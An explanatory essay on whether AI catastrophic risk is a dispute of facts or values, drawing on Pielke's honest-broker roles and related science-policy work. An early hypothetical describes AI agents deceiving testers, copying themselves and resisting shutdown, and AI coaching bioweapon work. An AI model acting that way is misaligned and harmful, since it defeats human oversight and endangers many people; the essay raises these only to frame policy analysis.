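# Is AI catastrophic risk a dispute about facts or about values? What the answer means for researchers who advise governments

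## What does it mean to call a policy dispute one of facts or one of values?

AI catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse, accident or the AI's own actions. Biased hiring software, lost jobs and online fraud don't count unless the harm reaches that scale. The term means the same thing whether someone puts the chance at one in a million or one in three.

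In one possible case of misuse, a small group wants to kill as many people as it can but has no trained biologist. An AI system coaches the group through the laboratory work and diagnoses each failed experiment. The group releases a virus, and tens of millions of people die before a vaccine arrives. The AI has no aims of its own and does only what its users ask.

In a loss of control, the danger comes from the AI itself. For example, a company might let thousands of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision) run its research and data centres. Training has left the agents with a goal slightly different from the one the company intended, and a shutdown would prevent them from achieving it. So they behave well during tests, copy themselves onto computers the company doesn't own, and make themselves useful to so many firms and governments that switching them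 off becomes difficult and then impossible. This would be a catastrophe even if nobody died, because people could never take back control.

Governments have to decide what, if anything, to do about such possibilities. They could require licences for the largest AI systems, make developers pay for the damage their systems cause, ban some kinds of research, or wait. Researchers who study the danger often advise them. According to a well-known claim about science advice, neutral advice works when people share values and are unsure only of the facts, but fails when their values clash. The claim derives from *The Honest Broker*, a 2007 book by Roger Pielke Jr., then a political scientist at the University of Colorado. Pielke's rule is stricter than this popular version, and the difference matters a lot for AI.

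### Four things to disagree about

Two legislators arguing over a bill that would make companies obtain a licence before training their largest AI systems may disagree about present facts. One may think that today's systems can already guide an untrained person through dangerous laboratory work, while the other thinks they can't. Researchers could largely settle this with an experiment in which some novices get an AI system and others get only a search engine, and both groups attempt the same harmless task to see which gets further.

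The two sides of a dispute over AI policy may disagree about forecasts, such as whether the systems of five years from now will be able to evade their developers' control. Evidence bears on such a forecast, but no one can confirm it until then. They may also disagree about causes. Both might accept the same account of today's systems and the same forecast of what happens without a law, yet disagree about whether requiring licences would make developers more careful or drive the work abroad. And they may disagree about what is desirable, such as how many years of delay in medical research a given reduction in the danger is worth, or whether it would be a loss if AI ran most institutions competently.

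Claims about facts, forecasts and causes belong together because each can be right or wrong. Pielke (2007) treats them alike in the chapter *Uncertainty*, where uncertainty means that more than one outcome is consistent with what we expect. The outcome may lie in the past, present or future, and examples range from the number of whales in the ocean to the roll of a die. Factual uncertainty therefore exists when more than one account of what is true, what causes what, or what will happen fits the evidence.

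The people affected by a decision have value consensus when they want the same outcome and rank the main trade-offs alike. They have value conflict when they want different outcomes, or weigh the same outcomes so differently that agreeing on the facts would not settle what to do. A shared wish to avoid extinction is not enough for consensus, since two people can have that wish and still differ enormously over what they would give up to make extinction less likely.

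One way to tell a dispute about facts from one about values is to ask whether the parties would still want different things done if they agreed on every fact. Suppose both legislators accept that the licensing law would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next twenty years from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and would delay new cancer treatments by a year. If one still votes for the law and the other against it, they disagree about values. Suppose instead that both would vote for the law if the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent, and against it if the chance were one in 10,000, but they disagree about which figure is closer to the truth. Their dispute is then about facts, even if it is heated.

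Real disputes are rarely only about facts or only about values, partly because a word like "risk" mixes the two. In *Pielke's Perspective*, a collection of columns, Pielke (2015) borrows an example from the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz. Plant geneticists who want better harvests see the risks of genetically modified crops differently from ecologists who want to protect natural systems. Before anyone can measure the risk, somebody has to decide what it is a risk to, such as human health or farm exports, and how to weigh it. Similarly, an estimate of "the risk from AI" depends on whether the estimator means the risk of deaths, of human extinction, or of the end of human rule.

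### The tornado and the abortion vote

Pielke (2007) uses a thought experiment in the book's fourth chapter, *Values*, to illustrate how much depends on whether a dispute is about facts or values, and the reviewer for American Scientist (2008) retells it. The reader is in an auditorium with fifty other people, and the group asks "What should we do?" in two situations. In the first, someone exclaims that a tornado is fast approaching, and the group has to decide whether to take refuge in the basement. In the second, the group has to decide whether their community should permit abortion.

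In the tornado case, everyone in the group wants to live, so they have little to argue about once they know when, where and how hard the tornado will strike. David Pannell of the University of Western Australia, in Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, adapts the story to make the choice harder. The basement is reasonably safe. A proper shelter some way off is completely safe, but a tornado would probably kill anyone it caught on the road. The group should go to the shelter if the forecast gives them an hour, and stay where they are if it gives them five minutes. A better forecast leads directly to a better decision, and the forecaster can supply it without having an opinion about where people should go.

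Facts have some bearing on the abortion debate too. In *Devaluing Science*, his review of the book for The New Atlantis, Jonathan Adler mentions research on fetal development and on the relative safety of different procedures. But no amount of such research would bring the two sides together, because they disagree about morals. Pannell writes that one side tends to use a new finding to strengthen a position it already held. Pielke, as Pannell summarizes him, contrasts how people use information in the two situations. In tornado politics they use it to evaluate their options and want the analysis to be comprehensive, whereas in abortion politics they use it to justify a decision they have already made and want it to be selective.

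Pielke does not think one kind of politics better than the other, and offers the two as extremes. Most real issues mix them.

### Four ways to answer a visitor

If information works so differently in the two cases, experts should presumably behave differently too. Pielke describes four roles they can take, and opens the book's first chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, with a visitor to a town who is looking for somewhere to eat dinner. The local resident is the expert, and the visitor is the decision-maker.

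A resident acting as a pure scientist takes no interest in the decision and hands over a copy of the government's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. More generally, a pure scientist publishes findings and takes no part in decisions. Pielke doubts that such people exist outside the first months of graduate school, because those who pay for research expect it to be useful.

The science arbiter waits for decision-makers to ask factual questions, answers them, and goes no further. A hotel concierge does the same when a guest asks whether a restaurant is open on Mondays or has vegetarian dishes. Pielke's usual example is the expert committee that advises a drug regulator.

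An issue advocate argues for a preferred policy and so narrows the choice, like someone who leads a visitor to one particular restaurant. In the closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), Pielke calls this a noble role in any democracy, but one so popular with scientists that it threatens to crowd out other roles.

The honest broker tells the visitor about all the restaurants in town. In *The Honest Broker* (2010), a review of the book for the magazine Alternatives, Brendon Larson adds that the broker would include the strengths and weaknesses of each. The broker sets out or widens the range of options and leaves the choice to others, much as a travel website lists flights without telling anyone where to go. The word "honest" can mislead, because advocates may be honest too. Brokers differ from advocates in their commitment to keeping the choice open. Pielke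 thinks committees are better than individuals at both brokering and arbitration, because any one person has biases and, on most policy issues, nobody knows everything that matters.

A researcher who studies AI deception could play the same four roles as the resident. As a pure scientist, she publishes a paper on how often AI systems mislead the people testing them. As an arbiter, she answers a senator who asks whether existing tests would catch this deception. As an advocate, she urges the senator to vote for the licensing bill. As a broker, probably working with colleagues who disagree with her, she describes licensing, compulsory testing, legal liability and inaction, and the likely effects of each.

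### Advocacy in disguise

Pielke describes a fifth role, stealth advocacy, which he does not recommend. A stealth advocate argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. In the restaurant example, the stealth advocate looks like a pure scientist or an arbiter but is steering the visitor towards a favourite restaurant.

In the Free Mind Podcast's *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript* (2023), Pielke discusses people who say that, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, the world has to cut its emissions by 50 per cent by 2030. They leave out a condition, which is that emissions must fall by a certain amount if governments want a reasonable chance of holding warming to 1.5 degrees. Diplomats negotiated that target, and no measurement of the atmosphere could have produced it. The interviewer, Matt Burgess,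 then asked about a scientist who says that without the cut the world will quite likely miss the target, that this worries her personally for reasons she gives, and that she therefore favours a particular policy. Pielke had no objection. This scientist is just as much an advocate, but her listeners can see where the evidence stops and her values begin. A researcher who announces that "the science says we must pause AI development" leaves out a similar condition, about how much danger is tolerable and what it is worth giving up to avoid it.

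Scientists can disguise advocacy as science without meaning to. In *Five Modes of Science Engagement*, Pielke (2015) recalls a lunch with members of the US National Academy of Sciences who wanted only to improve public understanding of their subject and to stay out of the political argument. Pielke thinks they couldn't do this on a heavily politicised issue. Each side has already attached itself to some of the science, so one side or the other will use whatever an expert says about the evidence, and "stealth advocacy is the result." This standard is demanding because it makes scientists answerable for how other people use a true statement. It's hard to see how anyone working on a contested subject could be sure of meeting it without discussing the politics openly.

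Pielke finds a mistaken theory of how knowledge leads to action behind much stealth advocacy. This theory, the linear model, holds that agreement on the facts must come first and will then bring agreement on policy. Adam Frank, in Public Radio East's *Are Scientists Naive About Politics* (2013), repeats an example that Pielke found on a US Environmental Protection Agency website. The agency explained that research reduces uncertainty, and that as understanding grows we change our assumptions about the effects of environmental problems "and how they should be addressed." Most of that is unobjectionable, but the last few words leap from a better understanding of a problem to a view of what ought to be done about it.

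Going straight from facts to policy does no harm in the tornado example, because everybody in the auditorium already agrees on the aim. Elsewhere it gives people a strong reason to fight about science when they really disagree about something else. Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans*, explains that under the linear model, the right to speak for the scientific consensus becomes a political prize. If the facts decide the policy, the natural way to beat an opponent is to attack their science. Pielke's main case is the reception of *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book by the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg that cast doubt on many environmental fears. *Scientific American* ran a set of replies under a heading that described them as science defending itself. Adler reports that Pielke thought it would have been more accurate to describe them as one political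 perspective defending itself against another, and that he noted such a heading would have carried far less authority.

### Two beliefs behind the roles

Pielke derives the four expert roles from two beliefs, one about science and one about democracy, each with two versions.

The belief about science is either the linear model or what Pielke calls the stakeholder model. In the stakeholder model, science meant to guide policy is never free of values, and the people who will use the knowledge should have some say in what gets studied and how. The belief about democracy follows either James Madison, the fourth US president, or the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. Madison, as Pielke reads him, saw politics as a contest between interest groups, with experts as one more resource for the contestants. Schattschneider thought the public cannot be expected to work out policies for itself.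 It chooses between alternatives that leaders and experts present, so somebody has to make those alternatives clear.

| | Madison: interest groups compete | Schattschneider: the public chooses among clear options |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear model** | Pure scientist | Science arbiter |
| **Stakeholder model** | Issue advocate | Honest broker |

The combinations make sense once one thinks them through. Somebody who holds that facts come first and that groups will fight it out can simply add to the common stock of knowledge and let each group take what it wants. With the same view of science but Schattschneider's view of democracy, an expert feels some duty to the people deciding, and makes herself available for questions. An expert who thinks that science for policy always serves some purpose, and that politics is a contest, may as well join a side. And one who thinks that science always serves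 some purpose, but that the public needs real alternatives, will try to lay them out. (The reviewer for American Scientist, among other critics, thought the grid too simple.)

These beliefs explain which role an expert will drift into on any issue, but they don't show that the role suits the issue. An expert who believes in the linear model will act as a pure scientist or an arbiter even in a debate about abortion, and much stealth advocacy begins this way.

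### Which role fits which dispute

In a column of April 2007, the month the book came out, Pielke gave a separate rule for when each role fits. Pielke wrote that the pure scientist and the science arbiter make most sense when people broadly share values and scientific uncertainty is "manageable (if not reducible)". The issue advocate and the honest broker are more appropriate when values conflict *or* when scientific certainty is in dispute. Pielke added that the second case includes "most political issues".

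The book's chapter on values uses the same two conditions. Pielke writes there that science plays a different part "in situations of values consensus and low uncertainty than in the opposite circumstances." That sentence doesn't cover cases where only one condition holds, but the "or" in the column does. Crouzat (2014), in *The Honest Broker*, a set of French slides on the book, turns the rule into a flow chart with three questions. The first is whether the decision combines a consensus on values with low uncertainty. If it does, a scientist who is in contact with the people making policy is an arbiter, and one who isn't is a pure scientist. If it doesn't, a scientist who wants to restrict the range of choices is an advocate, and one who doesn't is an honest broker.

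Facts-only advice therefore requires both agreement on values and low uncertainty about the facts. The popular version omits the second condition. Pannell concludes that science can help to resolve uncertainty but not conflicting values. That is true as far as it goes, but it also suggests that neutral experts are best suited to uncertain questions. Suppose everyone wants the same thing but nobody can establish the facts. The popular version treats this as the ideal occasion for neutral advice, whereas Pielke's rule calls for an advocate or an honest broker, just as it does in an abortion debate.

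The tornado fits this account even though the people in the auditorium begin by knowing almost nothing, because their uncertainty is manageable. Meteorologists understand tornadoes fairly well, and a forecast can narrow the possibilities before anyone has to move. Pielke's chapter on uncertainty concerns a harder sort, which research cannot remove and often increases. Crouzat lists three sources of doubt that no research will eliminate. The first is chance. The second is "myopia", which arises when a process keeps changing in ways that nobody has fully described, so that its past is a poor guide to its future. The third is intention, because outcomes depend on what people decide to do. Forecasts about advanced AI suffer from the second and third, because the systems change from one year to the next and how dangerous they become depends on choices that companies and governments have yet to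 make.

Deep uncertainty rules out a facts-only adviser even when everybody wants the same thing, for two reasons. First, if several accounts fit the evidence, an adviser who presents only one of them has narrowed the choice, whether or not she meant to. Second, when nobody can tell how large a danger is, people still have to decide how far to guard against it, and Adler points out that research can inform that judgement but cannot justify precaution by itself. An unresolved question of fact can therefore expose a disagreement about values, since two people who agree completely about what would count as a disaster may discover that they weigh safety differently only when the evidence runs out.

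Even when people share values and the facts are reasonably clear, the arbiter's role isn't always the most suitable. In an April 2007 column, Pielke illustrates the roles with a parent who takes a sick child to the doctor. A parent with time to spare may want answers about particular medicines, or a full list of treatments. If the child is close to death, the parent may well ask the doctor to make whatever decisions will save her. The parent and doctor have the same aim, and the parent wants the doctor to take over the choice. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe believe they are in something like the doctor's position, though they have to persuade far more people.

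The popular version is also vague about what "neutral" means. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, describes a "neutral advisor ideal" which holds that the core of science should be free of moral and political values and that experts should inform decisions without making them. The pure scientist and the arbiter try to meet both conditions. The honest broker tries to meet only the second, accepting that facts and values are mixed but leaving the decision to others. Under Pielke's rule, a clash of values therefore counts against advisers who offer facts alone, but not against a committee that compares licensing, liability, compulsory testing and inaction, explains who would gain and lose from each, and declines to pick one.

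## Does neutral advice fail when values clash?

A common claim about science advice is that setting out options neutrally works when people share values but are unsure of the facts, and fails when their values deeply conflict. If so, an honest broker, such as a committee that compares several policies and declines to pick one, would be useful to people sheltering from a tornado but useless to people voting on abortion.

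Pielke recommends a neutral broker, someone who clarifies policymakers' choices, for some contested issues. In a later restatement of his framework, he writes that policymakers especially need a broker when an issue is in political gridlock or requires highly specialised expertise. He thinks they can do without one when advocacy groups together already cover the available choices. Advice limited to facts, however, fails in a value conflict. Adler, in his review for The New Atlantis, writes that science can identify the best policy only in the rare cases where people broadly agree about values and have few options.

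The mistake is easy to make because people call both the science arbiter and the honest broker "neutral". An arbiter who tells a legislature how often babies born at 24 weeks survive hardly addresses the disagreement about abortion. A broker who describes the laws of five countries, and what happened to women and doctors under each, at least gives the legislators something to bargain over.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until Congress closed it in 1995, worked in the second way. *Honest Brokers and Concern Trolls* (2009), a blog post about Pielke's book, quotes a reviewer who says the office's reports identified a range of policies and related them to disagreements over both science and policy. This would have been of little use if members of Congress had all wanted the same thing.

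Pielke's rule is advice about what experts should try, so none of this proves that brokering works when values clash. Reviewers whom Pielke (2009) quotes on his blog thought the book's biggest shortcoming was that it didn't develop the honest broker's role more fully, and he accepted that the criticism was "well taken". The common claim that neutral advice fails when values clash might therefore misrepresent Pielke's view but still be correct about what happens in politics.

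### A grid of values and facts

Pielke's rule resembles earlier work by James Thompson and Arthur Tuden, who studied how organisations make decisions. In 1959 they sorted decisions by whether the people deciding agree about what causes what, and whether they agree about the outcome they want. Wardekker, de Boer and colleagues (2009), in *Tool catalogue frame-based information tools*, built a Dutch guide to planning for climate change around the resulting grid.

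Suppose a coastal town has to decide what to do about its sea wall. If everybody wants the same protection and the engineers agree on how high the water will rise, the town can calculate the answer. Thompson and Tuden call this computation, and it suits a bureaucracy, which can send each question to the right specialist. If everybody wants the same protection but the engineers disagree about how high the water will rise, no calculation will convince them all. The town then needs judgement, and should turn to a panel whose members are all competent to have a view and cannot overrule one another. The panel may have to decide by majority.

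If the engineers agree about the sea, but the hotel owners want a beach where the fishing fleet wants a harbour, the town needs a compromise. A moderate-sized body of representatives should work it out, because it can explore in detail what each side would accept. If the townspeople disagree about both the sea and what they want on the seafront, they will most likely avoid deciding. Thompson and Tuden see only one way forward then, which is inspiration. Somebody, perhaps a charismatic leader, offers a new vision that people can rally to.

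In 1995 the Dutch policy scholars Matthijs Hisschemöller and Rob Hoppe sorted policy problems in much the same way. They called a problem structured when people agree on both values and knowledge, unstructured when they agree on neither, and moderately structured when they agree on only one. *The Complexity of Environmental Problems*, a chapter by Tuinstra and de Wit for students at the Dutch Open University, reproduces a version that includes a role for science in each type of problem. The table combines the two schemes and adds the roles that follow from Pielke's rule.

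| | People want the same outcome | People want different outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts fairly certain** | *Method:* computation, by specialists in a bureaucracy. *Science as:* problem solver. *Pielke's rule:* pure scientist or science arbiter. | *Method:* compromise, in a representative body. *Science as:* mediator. *Pielke's rule:* issue advocate or honest broker. |
| **Facts uncertain or disputed** | *Method:* judgement, by a panel of equals. *Science as:* advocate. *Pielke's rule:* issue advocate or honest broker. | *Method:* inspiration, in an informal setting; otherwise people avoid deciding. *Science as:* problem recogniser. *Pielke's rule:* issue advocate or honest broker. |

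Pielke's rule gives the same advice in three of the grid's four cells. A town that agrees about what it wants but can't predict the sea gets the same advice as a town divided over its seafront, even though in the grid these are different problems with different remedies. The distinction is worth keeping because AI catastrophic risk may belong in the bottom left cell, if most people want to avoid a catastrophe and disagree about how likely it is.

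Confusing disputes about facts with disputes about values could do harm. A council that mistakes a disagreement about sea level rise for a clash of interests will invite a spokesman from each side and split the difference. That is a sensible way to divide a seafront between hotels and fishing boats. But if one group of engineers expects the water to rise by half a metre and another expects two metres, a wall built for a metre and a quarter may be too low or a waste of money, depending on which group is right.

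Having scientists act as advocates may be compatible with Thompson and Tuden's call for a panel to exercise judgement in the same cell, though the pairing seems odd. When everybody wants the same outcome, a scientist who argues hard for one account of the facts isn't taking sides between her fellow citizens' values, and a panel can hardly judge between rival accounts unless somebody makes the case for each. Advocacy about what is true or what would work is also milder than what Pielke's issue advocate does in a debate about abortion.

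Researchers who use the grid acknowledge that it is a rough tool. Tuinstra and de Wit warn that nobody can simply assign a problem to one cell, because people who see a problem differently are also likely to disagree about what kind of problem it is. Wardekker and colleagues make a similar point about a single committee, where some members may want to calculate while others want to bargain. They add that a problem can move from one cell to another. For example, when a group loses confidence in an expert it had relied on, a matter of computation becomes one of judgement.

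Sheila Jasanoff, the Harvard scholar who reviewed Pielke's book for American Scientist, thinks the line between tornado politics and abortion politics also shifts. Biologists have shown that skin colour doesn't correlate with significant differences in ability or behaviour, which removed a justification people once gave for racial discrimination. Technology can have the same effect. In 2008, Jasanoff thought new ways of reprogramming adult cells might defuse the quarrel over embryonic stem cells by giving researchers a morally neutral substitute. So a dispute that looks like a permanent clash of values may depend on a fact, or on the lack of an alternative.

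### The case for narrowing the choice

Jasanoff also gives the most direct argument for the common claim. She thinks that in sharp and intransigent conflicts of value, experts may serve society better by narrowing the range of options than by widening it. Her example is British research on human embryos. The Warnock Commission's 1984 report set a limit of 14 days, before which researchers may experiment on an embryo under state regulation and after which they may not. People who regarded the embryo as a human being and people who regarded it as a cluster of cells didn't have to resolve their disagreement, because they had a politically acceptable rule. A list of every possible limit, from a total ban to no limit, might well have given each camp its own option to defend.

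The example is suggestive, but Jasanoff gives it only two sentences and says only that people think the limit served science and the public. The commission also did more than give advice. Jasanoff praises experts who produce "a negotiated, knowledge-based consensus", and negotiation is what Thompson and Tuden prescribe for people who agree on the facts but want different things. So the Warnock report is decent evidence that a respected committee can calm a moral conflict by settling on one rule, but much weaker evidence that setting out the options would have made the conflict worse. The committee presumably looked at other limits before choosing 14 days, which means someone had to describe them.

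Jasanoff and Pielke also disagree about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. Pielke thought climate scientists had embraced it too eagerly, when what they knew would have supported a much wider set of policies. Jasanoff replies that there were good political reasons to support it at the time. A treaty keeps countries negotiating, so they may later change its terms, and many people preferred that to seeing the United States leave the talks. An expert who narrows the choice for this reason is making a political judgement about what will keep countries negotiating. That may be wise, but it is advocacy, and Pielke would ask only that the expert admit it.

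Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, gives a different reason to doubt that a fair list of options will help. He argues that nature is so complicated, and scientific disciplines so varied, that each side in an environmental dispute can usually assemble its own set of respectable facts. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". More research often gives every side more facts to choose from. Nobody can combine all the facts about something like climate change into one complete picture, so even people who aren't cherry-picking have to select.

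One of his cases is an experiment in which oceanographers planned to measure global warming by sending sound waves long distances through the ocean and tracking changes in their speed. Biologists and environmentalists feared the noise would harm whales and other marine mammals. The US National Research Council studied the question and could neither confirm the harm nor entirely rule it out. The oceanographers read its report as permission to go ahead, while the biologists read it as vindication. The two groups cared about different things, and the uncertainty let each interpret the report in its own favor.

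Neutral advice clearly failed here, in a way Pielke would have expected. The council had answered a factual question, as an arbiter does. A report comparing quieter equipment, other sites and other ways of measuring the ocean's temperature might have been better received.

Sarewitz's remarks on genetically modified food support the same conclusion. In many European countries, most people surveyed said they wouldn't buy it even if it were safe, good for the environment and cheaper than ordinary food. They worried about the motives of multinational companies, the future of European farming and how openly governments made decisions. Yet World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict the trade only on the basis of scientific risk assessments, so these objections had no legitimate place in the argument. Issues in Science and Technology's *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* adds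 that science is a poor proxy for political debate, partly because it often admits only people with credentials. A list of options could also leave out the public's objections if its compilers compared only health risks, but they can include those other concerns in the comparison.

Sarewitz raises one worry that counts against honest brokers as well as arbiters. Some researchers model several possible futures to suit different sets of values, and he suspects that these models could inflame a controversy by appearing to show more clearly who will win and who will lose. People may tolerate a vague policy that they would fight if they saw their own losses written down. He gives no example of this happening.

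Sarewitz proposes a political remedy for environmental disputes. He contrasts them with the US presidential election of 2000, which depended on Florida, where George W. Bush's certified lead was 537 votes and machines had failed to count more than 175,000 ballots. Finding the winner meant counting votes, which should have been an ideal job for experts. But an unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* later found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the institutions that produced it. Sarewitz wants environmental disputes to be handled in a similar way. He suggests, half playfully, a "quiet period" in which anyone making a scientific claim in public would also have to declare the values and interests behind it.

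Setting out options may still help. Sarewitz says one reason some political quarrels turn into quarrels about science is that the available policies are too few or too unappealing to attract agreement. An honest broker who finds a better policy would remove one of the causes.

### Partisans who look for a way through

The neutral broker may not exist. In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Bruce L. R. Smith compares an adviser with no institutional interest, agenda or prior values to a unicorn. He recalls a 2003 meeting in Washington where he asked two staff directors of a congressional science committee, one Republican and one Democrat, whom they turned to most often for scientific advice. The options he gave were committee staff, congressional researchers, think tanks and university scientists. Both said they would go to their favourite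 lobbyist. Lobbyists replied promptly, knew what Congress had to decide, and would present both sides fairly because a reputation for bad information would ruin them.

This is only an anecdote, and a lobbyist's accuracy depends on having to deal with the same people again next year. But the two directors didn't think they needed a neutral adviser to get a fair account, since they knew whom the lobbyist worked for and could allow for it.

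Dotson finds a more ambitious version of this idea in the work of Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale. Lindblom thought no expert has the time, information or value-free point of view to work out which policy serves the public interest. He believed all analysis serves some group, so he proposed that analysts become "thoughtful partisans". Like an issue advocate, a thoughtful partisan admits to working for particular interests and values, but she doesn't try to narrow the public's choice. She looks for a step her opponents could also accept. Lindblom called the wider process mutual adjustment. Coalitions form, break up and form again, and people discover workable policies by dealing with one another, sometimes without any official making a decision.

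Dotson suggests that a scientist who wants people to eat less meat might therefore stop telling them that saving the planet requires it, and instead work on making plant protein cheaper and more convenient. She would be giving up part of what she wanted because she had considered who would oppose her.

Dotson's main success story is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that were destroying the ozone layer. It depended on substitutes for CFCs. Some firms had begun to give up the chemicals under public pressure, and Greenpeace hired engineers to develop a CFC-free refrigerator coolant. By the time most of the bans came, less was at stake and a coalition supported them. Sarewitz's account is similar, though he gives more credit to the chemical company DuPont, whose alternatives aligned business interests with the calls for a phase-out. He also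 thinks the science was easier than in most environmental disputes because researchers could identify a single main cause, and he notes that diplomats were ready to cut CFC use before scientists had resolved the major questions.

The other example is the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts. Firms in the state pay a fee for using toxic chemicals. The fee alone might tempt them to hide what they use or switch to something equally dangerous but less well known. The institute's scientists work with firms and regulators to find and introduce safer alternatives at a reasonable cost. They don't first have to prove how much harm a chemical does, as federal regulators must before banning it. Dotson quotes Steve Rayner and Sarewitz's judgement that the firms "became constituents for safer chemicals", but gives no figures for how far the use of toxic chemicals fell.

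Both cases are encouraging, but neither involved values as far apart as those in the abortion debate. The makers of CFCs had money at stake but no moral attachment to the chemicals, so a profitable substitute removed most of their reason to resist. A cheap alternative can resolve a conflict of interests like this one, but it probably can't resolve a conflict over whether an embryo is a person unless it makes the question unnecessary, as Jasanoff hoped reprogrammed cells would.

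The examples are also less of a challenge to honest brokers than Dotson suggests. Pielke counts inventing new choices as part of a broker's work, and a safer solvent that nobody had thought of is a new choice. The thoughtful partisan differs mainly in that she is open about whose side she is on and helps build the coalition herself. Dotson admits that this approach tends to produce small steps, which is a serious drawback if a danger grows faster than the coalition does.

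### Mapping the consequences

The common claim assumes that people arrive at a debate with fixed values, so information can only help them get what they already want. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) rejects this assumption, drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people can't judge an aim separately from the means of achieving it. A person may stop wanting something once she learns what getting it would involve.

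In their proposal, the "pragmatic-enlightened model", researchers and the people affected first define the problem together, keeping rival definitions if they can't agree on one. The researchers then work out several complete pathways, each combining an aim with policies for reaching it. They trace each pathway's direct effects, any later effects that might cancel the benefit, and its effects on other things people care about. The public debates the results and politicians choose. After the chosen policy has run for a while, researchers study what happened, and their findings become the starting point for the next assessment.

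Edenhofer and Kowarsch give the example of a government that wants to keep global warming below 2 degrees as cheaply as possible. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, much of which comes from crops. Farmers clear land to grow them, which releases greenhouse gases and offsets some of the policy's climate benefit. Food prices rise. The government, which had considered only temperature and cost, now has to add food security to its aims and may reconsider the 2-degree target itself. Meanwhile, cleaner air has improved people's health, which nobody had counted as a reason for the policy. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote that changing one's values is "frequently the only way of solving a problem."

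They think this goes further than Pielke's honest broker, because the broker has no systematic way of leading people from a policy's consequences back to their aims. In practice, the difference is that people should reconsider the goal as well as the policy if the policy would have severe side effects, according to *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

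Even if nobody's values change, a map of this sort might show that people with incompatible worldviews favour some of the same measures. It might also show which trade-offs they are really arguing about. Both outcomes are more likely than a change in values, though more modest.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch's bioenergy example is hypothetical, and they offer no case in which an assessment led the two sides of a political dispute to revise their aims. They concede that the conflict would remain in many cases. Some policymakers and researchers are already sure which option is right and don't want anyone to challenge it. Many governments would rather not have their past policies evaluated.

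The map cannot be neutral in the sense of free from values either, because nobody can study every possible policy and somebody has to choose a few. Schattschneider warned that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". Edenhofer and Kowarsch would involve politicians and other interested groups in the selection and make sure that the pathways reflect the values in dispute. They would leave negotiation entirely to policymakers, a limit the Warnock Commission would have exceeded.

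### What governments did to the map in 2014

Ottmar Edenhofer had already had a chance to try the idea as co-chair of Working Group III, which assesses ways of cutting emissions for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The group's 2014 report partly followed the model. It compared what different levels of ambition would require under various assumptions about timing and technology, looked at side benefits, and included a chapter on ethics, but it didn't recommend a target.

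Authors decide what goes into the chapters of an IPCC report, but governments approve the short summary for policymakers line by line. At the approval meeting in Berlin in April 2014, delegates kept the tables that compared global pathways, including estimates of their warming and cost. They removed much of the text on international cooperation and figures that grouped countries' emissions by national income. Both remained in the full chapters.

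Delegates accepted findings about the choices open to the world but deleted material that suggested which countries owed what. A table showing that the world could hold warming to 2 degrees at a certain cost doesn't imply that any particular government should pay. A graph that sorts emissions by national income comes much closer to implying it, because negotiators had spent two decades arguing over which countries count as rich enough to act first. This is roughly what Sarewitz feared when he wrote about identifying winners and losers, except that the delegates avoided a public quarrel by leaving the information out.

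Kari De Pryck, who has written a history of the panel, describes the summaries as products of negotiation. Authors and delegates have to reduce thousands of pages to about thirty, and each has a different idea of what matters. To reach universal agreement, they soften the wording and avoid contentious subjects until the text neither upsets nor blames anyone. The problem continued after the 2014 report. In August 2021, a group called Scientist Rebellion leaked a draft of Working Group III's next summary because it feared that governments would weaken the text.

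This is a setback for Edenhofer and Kowarsch, who want assessments to identify the winners and losers from each policy. Governments refused to endorse some of the information that would have helped readers identify them. Nothing about the meeting suggests that delegates revised their aims after studying the pathways, which is what would distinguish this model from ordinary brokering. Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge in their 2015 article that studies of how past policies have worked sometimes face "severe opposition by certain governments".

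But the episode is a poor test of whether options help people to think. The delegates had come to approve a text that other countries might quote against them in the climate negotiations, and almost any government in that position will read defensively. They could also edit the text, whereas legislators who receive a report from an independent office can ignore it but can't remove an awkward graph. Edenhofer, Kowarsch and Flachsland didn't lose faith in their model, either. *Cartography of policy paths* (2014), their slides for a conference that June, still presented the mapping of policies as a new role for science.

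### The part of the claim that survives

The claim that setting out options neutrally fails when values clash is too strong as a general rule. Much of the best evidence for it, such as the report on the whales, concerns experts who supplied facts but no options. The Warnock report supports a narrower claim, that people in a moral deadlock eventually need somebody to propose a single rule, which an honest broker won't do. If failing means leaving the conflict unresolved, then honest brokers do fail, but Pielke never promised that they would resolve it. They leave the choice to others, who may not be able to make it.

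A defensible version of the claim is that setting out options cannot end a conflict of values, and helps people manage one only under certain conditions. The most basic, according to Wardekker and colleagues, is that the parties have some commitment to reaching agreement. A side that gains from deadlock will use any list of options to prolong the dispute. There also has to be a legislature, commission or court with the authority to make the bargain. The Berlin meeting suggests a further condition, that the people who stand to lose from an option shouldn't be able to delete it from the report. Even an excellent report may change very little unless these conditions hold. When they do, a broker can show opponents a measure they both accept or a technical alternative that neither had considered.

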